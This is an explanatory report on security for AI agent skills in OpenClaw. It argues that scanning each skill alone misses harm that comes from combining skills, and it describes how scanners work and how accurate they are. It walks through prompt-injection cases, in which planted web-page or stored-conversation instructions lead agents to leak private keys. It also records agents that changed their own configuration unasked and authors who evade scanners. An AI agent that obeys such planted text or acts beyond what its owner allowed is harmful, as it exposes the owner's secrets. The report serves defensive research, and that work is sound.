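# Why scanning code and text misses harmful agent behaviour that comes from combined configurations

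## What an agent's configuration is and what a scanner reads

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. A tool is a function that the surrounding program lets the model call, for example to run a shell command, read a file or send an email. The model chooses a call, the program runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops. An agent's configuration is everything that determines how it runs: its model, instruction files, memory, installed skills, tools, permissions and schedule.

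Security checks for agents mostly examine one part of a configuration at a time, usually an add-on that the user is about to install. A scanner looks for dangerous content in that part and returns a verdict. This is a sensible way to catch a trojan, but it gives a much weaker guarantee about the agent as a whole, because an agent can do harm even when no single part contains anything dangerous.

### The parts of a configuration

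OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, is a convenient case to take apart, since most of its configuration is plain text that anyone can open. It runs on a computer that the user controls and, as Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes, connects a model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The user chooses the model and can swap it for another. Most of the rest sits in a handful of text files. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *CONTRA*, worked with the seven that OpenClaw used at the time:

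| File | What it holds | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Soul | Values, tone and boundaries | Try to work things out before asking |
| Identity | Name, personality type, avatar | A name and an emoji |
| User | Facts about the owner | Time zone, preferences, current projects |
| Memory | Long-term notes that the agent keeps | Past decisions, lessons from mistakes |
| Tools | Notes on the local set-up | Names of devices |
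| Agents | Operating rules, including how to use memory | Confirm destructive actions that nobody requested |
| Heartbeat | A checklist to work through at intervals, with no prompt from the user | Look at the inbox and the calendar |

The layout has changed a little since, but the kinds of content are the same. The tool notes are now a section of the agents file (OpenClaw, *Agent workspace*), and scheduled jobs have replaced the heartbeat file (OpenClaw, *Heartbeat migration*). A new installation gets one such job by default, normally running every 30 minutes.

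By default, two of these files give the agent slightly conflicting instructions. Under OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the agent should be resourceful before asking and come back with answers instead of questions. Under OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, it should confirm destructive or irreversible actions that the user did not ask for. Both instructions are reasonable, but when they conflict, how much the agent confirms depends on the model.

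Both the user and the agent can write these files. The soul template ends with an invitation for the agent to update it. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a researcher who ran OpenClaw on a small office computer found a "strategic decision filter" in the user file that the agent had inferred from watching, without being told. When Bau Lab's agents needed email, they installed and configured a mail bridge, began sending messages and wrote down how they had done it. So the configuration a user reviewed on the first day may differ from the one running a month later.

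A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. It is the part of an agent's configuration that most often comes from a stranger. According to *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026), a skill's main document, SKILL.md, opens with a name, a description and sometimes a list of the tools the skill is expected to use, followed by the instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. Users get skills from code repositories or from a registry, a public site such as ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw. A skill gives an agent a capability, a kind of action that the skill makes possible, such as posting to a particular service or archiving a folder.

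### One context and one set of permissions

OpenClaw's *System prompt* explains that on every turn the program assembles a block of text, which the model receives along with the conversation. The personal files go in directly, up to a size limit. Skills go in as a list of names, descriptions and file locations, and the model opens a skill's full instructions when it judges that the task needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* calls this staged loading progressive disclosure. It is meant to avoid filling the model's context with instructions it doesn't need for the current task.

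Once a skill is open, its author's instructions, the owner's preferences and the agent's own notes are all text in one context. A sentence about tone in the soul file can affect how the model carries out step four of a skill whose author never saw it. The mix of text also varies between runs. OpenClaw keeps the long-term memory file out of group conversations, and under the seven-file layout it gave sub-agents (helper runs that an agent starts for part of a job) only the agents and tools files. It also truncates files that exceed the limit. A warning that the owner recorded in memory may therefore be missing from some runs.

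Skills in the same agent share permissions too. Gandhi and colleagues assume in their threat model that the settings of the program running the agent, not a skill's list of expected tools, decide which operations are allowed, whichever skill prompted them. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains that these settings apply to each agent. One agent can have full access and another read-only access, but two skills inside one agent share that agent's access. Skills also share secrets. When a user supplies an access key for one skill, OpenClaw places it in the environment of the whole agent run and removes it when the run ends.

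An OpenClaw agent's workspace folder is only its starting directory, and its commands can reach the rest of the machine unless the user turns on a sandbox, an isolated environment in which actions cannot affect real systems. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, shell commands on the host run without approval prompts by default, a deliberate choice for a single owner who trusts the set-up. OpenClaw describes the safety rules in the prompt as advisory and points users who want enforcement to tool policies, approvals and sandboxing. An agent whose rules require confirmation before deleting anything can therefore still delete without it if the model makes a mistake and the permissions allow it.

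### What a scan takes in and what it returns

A per-artifact scan reads one artifact, without running the agent, and returns a verdict on it. An artifact is any part of a configuration that someone can check alone, and in practice it is nearly always a skill. ClawHub's own audit is typical. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, it reads a single submitted release: the instructions, the declared permissions and environment variables, the install steps, the metadata and the included files. It returns a status (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, if the audit completes), a risk level and a list of findings. The risk level separately rates how much power the release would have in normal use, so an honest skill for publishing posts may be marked Review with medium risk.

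The main test is coherence, meaning whether a skill's name, description, requested authority and actual content fit together as a user would expect. Power alone does not count against a skill, since a backup tool, for example, needs to read files.

Other scanners also assess one skill at a time, whatever methods they use internally. Under the partnership OpenClaw announced with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, the service took one zipped skill and returned "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". Cisco's *Skill Scanner* takes a skill's directory and returns findings with a severity. It can also scan a folder of skills, but it analyses each one separately; Gandhi and colleagues note that its one cross-skill option compares the skills' descriptions for overlap. Cisco warns that a skill with no findings may still carry risk, and JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* defines "suspicious" as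 behaviour that could be malicious or benign depending on context that the scanner does not have.

That missing context is most of the configuration:

- The other skills. A scanner with one folder in front of it cannot tell whether the directory that this skill writes to is one that another skill publishes.
- The personality and memory files, which may contain, say, a standing request not to bother the owner with questions.
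- The model. The researcher in the Hugging Face account found that Claude took the initiative under OpenClaw, while OpenAI's Codex kept asking for permission to do things that the researcher had already requested. This is one user's impression, but it concerns exactly the sort of difference that decides whether a risky step goes ahead.
- The permissions that the agent really holds. The scanner has only the ones that the skill's author declared.
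- The task.
- The data that the agent meets at run time, such as web pages, emails and the contents of files.

A different kind of check could cover some of these gaps, because the other skills, the personal files, the model and the permissions are already on the user's machine at installation. The task and the run-time data mostly do not exist yet, so any check made at installation can at best rely on guesses about them.

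### Four ways a clean verdict can precede harm

If a skill passes its scan and the agent that uses it later does something harmful, there are four different possible explanations. People who discuss scanner failures do not always distinguish them.

The skill's author may have hidden malicious content in a form that the scanner failed to recognise.

The artifact may also have changed after the check. An author can publish an update, and anyone with write access to the skill folder can edit the files in place. By default, OpenClaw watches for such edits and picks up a changed SKILL.md on the agent's next turn, even in the middle of a session. Its arrangement with VirusTotal included daily re-scans to catch later changes, but re-scanning the published copy can't detect edits on the user's own disk.

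An honest author may also leave a weakness in a skill. Gandhi and colleagues call such a skill vulnerable rather than malicious. One of their examples is a command that downloads a script from an address whose contents can change and runs it immediately. Another is an instruction to act on fetched content without validating it. Because the flaw is in the package, a better scanner could in principle find it.

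The remaining explanation, and the subject of this report, is that every part was harmless and the harm came from combining them. Unlike in the other three cases, the package may contain nothing for the scanner to find. Its content is what it appears to be, has not changed, and does its job acceptably on its own.

Gandhi and colleagues illustrate the case with two skills by different authors. The first makes local backups by copying the user's Amazon cloud credentials and SSH private keys, which grant access to remote machines, into a recovery archive in a shared cache directory. The second helps with debugging by preparing a bundle of information for technical support. As it does so, it uploads recent files from that directory to a public clipboard service, a website where anyone can read what others have pasted. The debugging skill's author assumed that the directory would contain only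 diagnostic files, which may well have been true on a machine without the backup skill. With both installed, the user's private keys can end up on a public web page.

In their example, the agent opens a web page during an ordinary job and follows instructions that an attacker planted there (a technique known as prompt injection). It runs the backup and then the support bundle, without the attacker modifying either skill. The same result could occur without an attacker if an owner asks for a backup in the morning and for help with a crash in the afternoon, provided the archive still counts as a recent file. Nöther and colleagues study only cases without an attacker, in which ordinary settings lead an agent to commit a harmful act without manipulation or a direct request for it. They also look beyond pairs of skills, since a personality file or a vaguely worded task can supply the remaining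 condition for harm.

A careful scanner might flag the backup skill and reasonably rate it high risk because it copies private keys. But the user wanted a backup tool and would learn nothing new from a warning that it reads sensitive files. A useful warning would be about the cache directory, and what it should say depends on what else is installed. Gandhi and colleagues explicitly assume that people collect skills from different authors at different times, possibly without anyone ever reviewing them together.

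The leak also depends on several conditions holding at once. It won't happen if the backup goes to a private folder, if the agent has no permission to send data to unknown sites, if the model detects keys in the bundle and stops, or if the owner has to approve each upload and reads the list of files first. People disagree about which of these points is the best place to intervene, and they hold four different positions.

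One approach is to improve the per-artifact scan, so that fewer weak or needlessly powerful skills reach users' machines. Gandhi and colleagues, who also work on single-skill scanning, add set-level analysis, which examines all the installed artifacts together, without running the agent, for dangerous connections such as the shared cache directory. Nöther and colleagues favour behavioural testing, which runs the assembled agent in a controlled environment and records what it does. The last approach is to restrict what the agent may do and to rely on runtime monitoring, which watches its actions in real use and may or may not be able to block them. This is close to OpenClaw's own advice to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage.

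## The case for scanning each part before it is installed

Most documented attacks through ClawHub used packages that were malicious on their own. Koi Research, a security company, audited 2,857 ClawHub skills in early 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, which it described in a report on the ClawHavoc campaign. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) puts the later count at 824. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) traces 314 malicious skills to a single ClawHub account. The set-up instructions for one of them, named "Yahoo Finance", included downloading and running a program from an unrelated site. On a Mac, that program stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

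A suspicious reader could have rejected that skill without knowing what else the victim had installed or which model ran the agent. A per-artifact scan lacks this context, but the context hardly matters for threats of this kind.

Before installation, a skill has also had no access to files, keys or the network, so a user who rejects it loses only the skill. Scanning is fast and cheap as well. When Gandhi and colleagues ran their single-skill scanner over 1,587 public skills, the fixed rules took a median of 0.04 seconds per skill, and a language model's review of the instructions took a median of 5.3 seconds. Including a further model pass to check the findings, the whole run used about 9.5 million input tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), or roughly 6,000 per skill.

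A registry can scan each release once and share the result with everyone who downloads it. Human reviewers are not doing this work. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026, almost twice as many as 91 days earlier, and 78% of them had neither a star nor a comment.

### Inside a scanner

The simplest check is a hash lookup. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing the file changes the string. The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that ClawHub, a skill registry, uses VirusTotal to check its skills. ClawHub packs each skill into an archive with fixed timestamps and compression, so that identical files always produce the same hash, and looks for that hash in VirusTotal's database. If the database already holds a model-written review of the package, ClawHub gets the verdict immediately. Otherwise it uploads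 the package for analysis. OpenClaw approves "benign" skills automatically, leaves "suspicious" ones available with a warning and blocks downloads of "malicious" ones. Skills are also re-scanned daily, which can help even when a package has not changed, because antivirus companies keep adding signatures for newly discovered malware.

Pattern rules can catch packages that nobody has examined. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, an open-source scanner, looks for 64 patterns, including commands that fetch a script and run it immediately, requests for administrator rights, signatures of known malware and dependencies with no fixed version. It adds 50 points for each critical finding, 25 for each high-severity one, 10 for each medium and 5 for each low, then multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. It recommends "do not install" for any score above 50, so one critical finding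 in a skill with scripts, which scores 65, is enough.

Simple matching raises many false alarms, since a skill that warns against a dangerous command contains the same words as one that tells the agent to run it. Gandhi and colleagues use 41 rules, some of which discard a match if the surrounding text negates the instruction or presents it as an example of an attack.

A scanner has to follow data through the program to find out whether a secret can leave the machine. In this technique, called taint tracking, the scanner marks the sources where values enter, such as a file or a web page, and the sinks, which are sensitive operations where a bad value does damage, such as a shell command or an outgoing request. It then follows each value from source to sink through assignments and function calls.

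Gandhi and colleagues attach two labels to each source. Integrity records whether a value may control an operation, and confidentiality records whether the program may disclose it. Text from a public web page is harmless to disclose, but anyone could have written it, so the scanner reports a possible fault if that text reaches a shell command. If an access key, which is confidential, reaches an outgoing request, the scanner marks the flow as unresolved because the code does not show whether the user approved the recipient.

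Another check compares what a skill declares with what it contains. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) define two sets of capabilities, both drawn from one list of 29. *D* contains the capabilities that the skill's description and metadata declare, and *A* contains those present in its code and instructions. The difference *A* − *D* is what the skill does without disclosing it, and *D* − *A* is what it declares but never does. If a note-taking skill declares only file access but its script also sends data over the network, the network capability is in *A* − *D*. Parsers and code analysers identify capabilities where they can, and a language model reads the prose. The pipeline discards any capability that the model cannot support with a quoted passage.

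A language model can also review a skill's instructions for danger. In Gandhi and colleagues' scanner, the reviewing model has no tools and must treat the skill's text as untrusted. It looks for instructions that let outside content control an action or that bypass the user's approval. Their example is a sentence telling the agent to treat commands from a retrieved page as approved by the user and to execute them. Keyword rules struggle to tell whether such a sentence is a dangerous order or a harmless quoted example of what to avoid. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model, caught the Yahoo Finance skill through this kind of review. It found an instruction to run an outside program in a package that contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged.

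Because all these checks produce false alarms, some scanners add a final validation step. Gandhi and colleagues send each finding to a model that must confirm, with quotations, that the behaviour is part of the skill, that content from outside the user's control can reach it, and that the result exceeds what the user authorised. On one benchmark, a similar step cut the false positive rate (the share of safe cases flagged) from 33.5% to 4.6%, while recall (the share of dangerous cases flagged) fell only from 96.5% to 96.0%.

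ClawHub later adopted a final judge as well, a model-based reviewer named ClawScan. Its verdict is based on the results of OpenClaw's own code analysis, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, along with the skill's origin and moderation history. A SkillSpector finding alone cannot block a skill.

The three inputs mostly flag different skills. Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, compared them on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of these, and in 82% of those cases only one did. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector flagged 7%. Of the 25,504 it judged suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector flagged 75%. VirusTotal mostly detects malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector mostly detects excessive authority and poor disclosure. A registry that relied on only one of them would miss much of what the other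 finds.

### How accurate the scanners are

Accuracy depends heavily on the test cases and on what the testers count as dangerous:

| Source | Scanner | Test cases | Counted as dangerous | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Their own | 556 skills from SkillTrustBench | Malicious or suspicious | 95.9% | 4.2% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Their own | 1,000 skills from MalSkillBench | Malicious | 91.0% | 1.2% |
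| Wu and colleagues | Their own | 906 skills, including 360 synthetic attacks | Malicious | 92.8% | 2.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Their own | The 454 of those from a collection of real skills | Malicious | 63.6% | 2.4% |
| Xiong and Zhang | ClawHub's language-model scanner | 276 ClawHub skills | In need of human review | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| Xiong and Zhang | ClawHub's code analysis | The same 276 | In need of human review | 21.7% | 4.6% |
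| Xiong and Zhang | VirusTotal | The same 276 | In need of human review | 25.1% | 15.5% |

Gandhi and colleagues' scanner had the best recall, flagging 374 of the benchmark's 390 dangerous skills. It also flagged 7 of the 166 safe ones. A rival, SkillSieve, had a false positive rate of 0.60% but found only 55.38% of the dangerous skills. A fast first filter had cleared nearly all the dangerous skills that SkillSieve missed before the language model could read them.

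That benchmark consists mostly of deliberately malicious skills. To see how the scanner handled ordinary ones, Gandhi and colleagues ran it on the 1,587 skills mentioned above, which came from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. The scanner reported 59 findings, and three outside analysts confirmed 53 of them, a precision (the share of flags that are right) of 89.8%. All 53 were good-faith weaknesses. The analysts rated 41 as low severity, 11 medium and one high.

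In one case, a skill for the Streamlit project tells the agent to treat the details of a reported issue as its specification and to work without pausing for approval. Anyone who can write an issue can therefore steer the agent. The researchers built a working attack for each of the 41 distinct weaknesses behind the findings.

It is harder to say how many weaknesses the scanner missed. The analysts searched 52 skills by hand and found nine weaknesses, eight of which the scanner had also reported. But those skills came from repositories where the scanner had already found something, and nine cases are too few to estimate a general miss rate.

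Wu and colleagues' scanner was much less successful against real malware than against synthetic attacks. It caught only 28 of 44 real malicious skills, though it did better on them than the two alternatives they tested, a rule-based scanner and a single review by the same language model.

The lowest figures come from Xiong and Zhang, who had two people with security experience label 180 skills without seeing any scanner's output. They drew the sample from the 276 skills whose exact scanned version they could recover, and weighted the results to represent that pool. Their "flag" meant a definite concern that deserved human review, which is much broader than malice, so VirusTotal's recall of 25% doesn't mean that it misses three quarters of all malware. A clean result is still weak evidence of quality. Based on the reviewers' labels, about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged deserved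 a closer look.

### Why a mismatch is not malice

Wu and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks also compared the declared and actual capabilities of 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry, and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. The share rises to 91.0% when skills that share a name are counted separately and mismatches set aside by the grouping step are included.

Treating every mismatch as an attack would label most of the registry malicious. Mismatches usually come from oversight, such as when an author copies a template that lists permissions the skill never uses, or adds a helper script and forgets to mention it. A combination of fixed rules and a language model classified 163,754 of the mismatches by likely cause, attributing 81.1% to oversight (including some ambiguous cases) and 18.9% to hostile intent.

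The classifier judged about 10% of the undisclosed file operations hostile, compared with 56% for credentials and 96% for instructions that try to override or manipulate the agent. These percentages are estimates because a human study checked a sample of the extracted capabilities but not the intent labels. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill*, a summary from the company's threat research team, recommends asking authors to correct their documentation in ordinary cases and reserving security review for the rest.

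A perfect match doesn't mean a skill is safe either. The backup skill described earlier could declare that it reads private keys and writes an archive, and still pass the comparison.

### What a scan can verify

A scan can establish five kinds of fact about a package:

- **The identity of a file.** A matching hash shows that the package is the same one that somebody examined before. For a package that nobody has examined, it gives no information.
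- **The presence of a known payload.** A signature match shows that the package contains code or text that analysts have already linked to malware. A missing match shows only that the database had no entry for it.
- **A data path inside one program.** Taint tracking can show that a secret read in one function can reach a network request in another. Coverage varies by language. Wu and colleagues trace values between functions in Python, but in JavaScript and shell scripts they only check whether a source and a sink occur in the same file.
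- **An undeclared capability.** The scanner can point to a network call that the skill's declaration omits. This requires a declaration, and Gandhi and colleagues skip the comparison when the author has supplied none.
- **An unpinned source.** A skill may install a dependency without fixing its version or fetch a script from an address whose contents can change. The scanner can then show that tomorrow's installation may contain something it has not examined.

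A reviewer can often confirm such a finding by hand, because scanners report the file and line behind it. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends specific remedies for several of these findings, such as pinning the dependency or correcting the declared permissions. This is a strength of scanning before installation, because an author can fix a fault before it reaches any user.

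### Limits of principle

Engineers can close some of the gaps in today's scanners, for example by supporting more programming languages. Other limits would remain.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to what a program does, not to its text, so a scanner can always determine whether a file contains the word "sudo", but it cannot always determine whether the program will ever send a key to a stranger.

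Suppose a scanner could always determine whether a program leaks a key. For any program *P*, we can write another that runs *P* with no access to the key or the network and then, if *P* finishes, leaks the key. This new program leaks the key exactly when *P* finishes, so the scanner could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

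Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, made a similar argument about virus detection in the 1980s. A programmer can take any supposedly perfect detector and write a program that runs it on the program's own code. The program spreads if the detector reports "clean" and does nothing if it reports "virus", so the detector is wrong either way.

A scanner must therefore miss some dangerous programs, flag some safe ones or leave some undecided. But the theorem gives no error rate, and a scanner may still get excellent results on the programs people actually write. SkillSieve's misses, for instance, came from a hasty filter.

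Python code has a defined meaning, but the effect of a written instruction in a skill depends on the model that reads it. Gandhi and colleagues planted malicious instructions in a stored conversation that an agent would later retrieve. With the same texts and skills, an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex followed the instructions in 2 of 12 runs, and one running GLM-5 followed them in 7 of 12. The programs around the models also differed, so the models may not account for the whole gap. In another of their tests, the gap nearly disappeared (5 of 12 against 6 of 12).

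The scanner's model also has to interpret the text, so its verdict predicts the agent's behaviour only to the extent that the agent's model responds to the text in the same way. This may partly explain why scans had passed most of the skills that Nöther and colleagues later made misbehave.

The same capability can also be benign or harmful depending on its use. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that uses its owner's existing login to copy their meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawScan judged it clean. Both results are reasonable, because the skill handles sensitive data but does so openly and for the purpose its user wants.

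SkillSpector's "data exfiltration" findings show the same ambiguity across the registry. They occurred in about 2.9% of the skills that ClawScan judged clean and 3.9% of those it judged suspicious, so they barely distinguish the two groups. An email summariser that posts to a channel its owner chose does much the same things as a spying tool. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their flow analysis records the type of operation but not the destination, so a skill's call to its own service looks like a call to any other server. Recording the destination would help, but it would not show whether the user had agreed to send that data there.

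### The value of an imperfect filter

Defenders of scanning can accept these limits. OpenClaw did so when it announced its VirusTotal partnership, telling users that a malicious instruction in plain language would not trigger a virus signature and that a clean scan did not make a skill safe. Defenders can still argue that a filter can be worth running even if it misses some threats, as long as it removes the most common one with little effort. Such a filter is well suited to catching a publisher who uploads 314 skills built around the same trick.

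The registry's figures loosely fit this argument. Koi Research judged about 12% of the skills in its early audit malicious. In the snapshot that Koc and colleagues took on 31 May 2026, after ClawHub had introduced scanning, ClawScan classified 0.3% as malicious. The two assessments used different criteria, and the later one covered more than twenty times as many skills, so scanning cannot explain the whole difference.

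Some malicious skills still get through, and authors who know how a scanner works can write packages to evade it. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, two of which delivered password-stealing software for macOS. OpenClaw deleted all five after the report. One team's count doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows why defenders describe scanning as one layer of security.

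The argument is convincing for malicious packages but much weaker when no part is malicious. A filter that removed every trojan from ClawHub would still admit the legitimate backup and debugging skills, since it would check each one separately.

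## The case for analysing the installed set as a whole

The backup skill and the debugging skill each deserve to pass a scan, but the combination should fail. The evidence is on the user's disk before the agent runs, because the skills' files name the directory that one writes to and the other uploads from. People who favour set-level analysis therefore conclude that a scanner should examine everything installed as a single set. This keeps the main advantage of scanning, a warning before anything has happened, without assuming that components that are safe separately are also safe together.

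### A counterexample with three capabilities

A short proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) shows that the assumption is false. The paper describes an agent as a set of capabilities plus a set of rules about what those capabilities make possible. Together, the two sets form a capability hypergraph, a graph in which a link can start from several nodes at once instead of only one.

Each rule has a set of preconditions *S* and a set of effects *T*. It fires only when every member of *S* is present, and then adds every member of *T*. In Spera's example of a travel-booking agent, finding the best price requires all three of the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

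The closure of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the agent can reach from *A*. The analyst computes it by starting with *A*, applying every rule whose preconditions are all present, adding the effects, and repeating until nothing new appears. The analyst also names a set *F* of forbidden outcomes, and *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains none of them.

Suppose there are three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and a single rule under which *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. Only *f* is forbidden.

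- From {*u*₁}, the rule cannot fire because *u*₂ is missing. So cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, which is safe.
- From {*u*₂}, the rule cannot fire because *u*₁ is missing. So cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, which is also safe.
- From {*u*₁, *u*₂}, the rule fires. So cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe.

Two safe sets can therefore have an unsafe union, and a check that looked only at each set alone would have approved both.

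Checking the parts one by one can miss *f* only if some rule needs several preconditions together. Suppose instead that every rule had just one precondition, and let *C* be the union of cl(*A*) and cl(*B*). Any rule that can fire from *C* has its precondition in cl(*A*) or cl(*B*), and that closure already contains the rule's effects. No rule can add anything to *C*, so cl(*A* ∪ *B*) = cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*). If neither closure contains *f*, the combined one can't contain it either.

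Real tasks often have joint preconditions. Spera found at least one in 42.6% of 900 task records from two public benchmarks for agents that use several tools. An automatic rule inferred the dependencies for most of the records, and a tenth of the sample was checked by hand. These were ordinary steps in ordinary tasks, so the figure indicates how common joint preconditions are but doesn't measure how often they are dangerous.

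### The backup example as a computation

Spera's capabilities are functions such as searching for flights, but a node can just as well stand for a fact about the user's machine. The leak from the backup and debugging skills then needs five nodes:

- *b*: the agent has the backup skill
- *d*: the agent has the debugging skill
- *n*: the agent may send data to outside sites
- *k*: the user's private keys are in the shared cache
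- *f*: the keys are on a public web page

Two rules connect them. The backup skill puts the keys in the cache, so *b* produces *k*. The debugging skill uploads what it finds there if the permissions allow it, so *k*, *d* and *n* together produce *f*.

| Starting set | Closure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {*b*, *n*} | {*b*, *n*, *k*} | Safe |
| {*d*, *n*} | {*d*, *n*} | Safe |
| {*b*, *d*} | {*b*, *d*, *k*} | Safe |
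| {*b*, *d*, *n*} | {*b*, *d*, *n*, *k*, *f*} | Unsafe |

The computation is fast. For each rule, the program keeps a count of the preconditions still missing, lowers the count whenever one becomes available, and fires the rule when the count reaches zero. With *n* capabilities, *m* rules and at most *k* preconditions per rule (*n* and *k* are numbers, not nodes), running time grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. A user's machine could easily repeat the computation each time someone adds a skill.

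The set {*b*, *d*, *n*} is a minimal unsafe set, meaning that it is unsafe but becomes safe if any one member is removed. An owner can use such a set to choose a fix, which here could be uninstalling either skill or withdrawing the network permission. Changing the backup folder would also work, because it would delete the rule that leads from *b* to *k*.

Spera's definitions give a fast way to check whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set. One closure run confirms that the set is unsafe, and one further run per member confirms that removing it restores safety, so a set of ten needs eleven runs. This conflicts with the paper's statement that the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that a fast general method probably doesn't exist. Listing every minimal unsafe set is slow, because there may be exponentially many. If a harmful outcome needs 20 ingredients and either of two skills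 can supply each one, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets.

Adding a capability can never shrink the closure, so every subset of a safe set is safe. A single run over everything installed therefore covers any combination of skills the agent picks for a task. It also means that nothing the owner adds can make an unsafe set safe, so the calculation has no natural place for a safeguard. An analyst can represent an on-off setting by making "uploads go out without approval" a further precondition of the leak. A model that usually but not always detects private keys in a bundle is harder to represent, because it needs a rule that applies only with some probability. Spera leaves such rules to future research.

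### Older forms of the result

Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. The rules are Horn clauses, statements of the form "if *p* and *q*, then *r*", whose theory dates from the 1970s. In a follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera translates the whole framework into a simple form of Datalog, a long-established database query language. The original paper's contribution is to apply this mathematics to agents assembled from separate parts.

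Computer security researchers met the same problem in the 1980s. They wanted separate teams to be able to build and verify the components of a large system, and then to rely on the assembled system. One property they hoped to verify was noninterference, which means that users with access to secrets cannot affect what users without access observe. Daryl McCullough studied whether connected components keep this property, in work that includes *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts that he showed components can each have the property when the system they form does not.

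*Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) gives a simpler example. Two systems encrypt the same message with the same key. One publishes only the encrypted text, and the other only the key. Each system protects the message on its own, but anyone who sees both outputs can read the message. This is the three-node example again, with the encrypted text as *u*₁, the key as *u*₂ and the readable message as *f*.

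McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes a different property, restrictiveness, which can be checked one system at a time because connecting any collection of restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that ordinary noninterference is also preserved as long as the connections contain no feedback. The difficulty persists in practice, however. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed that a condition enforced by several working program checkers can fail when two programs that satisfy it run side by side.

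This history qualifies Spera's claim that better component design cannot repair the failure. Requiring each component to be safe on its own is not enough, but a stricter requirement on each component can be. If a registry refused every skill that writes secrets to a shared directory, a per-artifact scan could enforce the rule and the backup leak could not occur. However, the registry would also refuse the backup skill to the many users who have no other skill that reads the directory. Set-level analysis is attractive because it can let those users install the skill.

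### What happened on Android

Android phones offer the closest precedent for installed skills. Android runs each app in isolation with its own permissions, but lets apps pass messages to one another. *Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques* (2016) describes a contacts app with no internet access and a news app with no access to contacts. If the contacts app passes its data to the news app, the news app can send the user's address book to a stranger, although the user gave neither app permission both to read contacts and to use the internet.

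Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming*, built a tool that works much like Spera's closure. It records which protected resources each app can reach and what the app can send to and receive from other apps. It then uses rules written in the logic language Prolog to find groups of apps that could jointly carry out a known kind of attack and have a channel between them. The researchers ran the tool on more than 50,000 apps. They deliberately counted honest cooperation as a match, because apps that share a file for good or bad reasons can behave identically, and a person or a slower analysis has to tell them apart.

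Bosu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Collusive Data Leak and More*, traced data between apps in more detail, across 110,150 of them. Analysing the apps individually took about 6,340 machine-hours, but matching senders with receivers then took only 82 minutes. The same split would suit skills. A registry could analyse each skill once, and the user's machine could quickly match it against whatever else is installed. Set-level analysis would then build on per-artifact scanning rather than replace it.

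The Android results also depend heavily on definitions. Bosu and colleagues reported about 5.7 million potentially sensitive channels from 1,792 sending apps. In the cases they classed as leaks, about 97% of the exits were the phone's own log or its store of app settings. When they excluded those two, 15,109 leaking links remained. They also read the code of ten pairs by hand, and in five of them the receiving app would accept the message but had no code to use it.

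Skills are harder to analyse than Android apps in one respect. Apps communicate mostly through interfaces that a program can find in their code. Skills can also pass information through the agent's context, where the only connection between them is that the model read one text and then acted on another.

### Who supplies the rules

A closure reveals only the harms that its rules can derive. If nobody has recorded that a support bundle may pick up another skill's files, the closure for the backup and debugging skills contains no leak, and the pair passes. Blasco and colleagues acknowledge that their tool is limited to known types of collusion. Spera suggests learning the rules from records of what agents have done, but leaves open how much data this would take.

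The forbidden set raises a similar difficulty, because not every harm can be named in advance. Posting private keys on a public page can be, and it is bad for nearly everyone. Many other harms depend on what a particular owner wants. For example, an agent tidying an inbox might delete messages the owner meant to keep, but the set can't simply forbid deleting messages, because owners sometimes ask for that.

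Tools for real agents deal with this by applying a few broad rules to any combination of skills or tools, instead of modelling each one in detail. Their builders give up the completeness of the closure and check only for known dangerous patterns.

### The lethal trifecta and toxic flows

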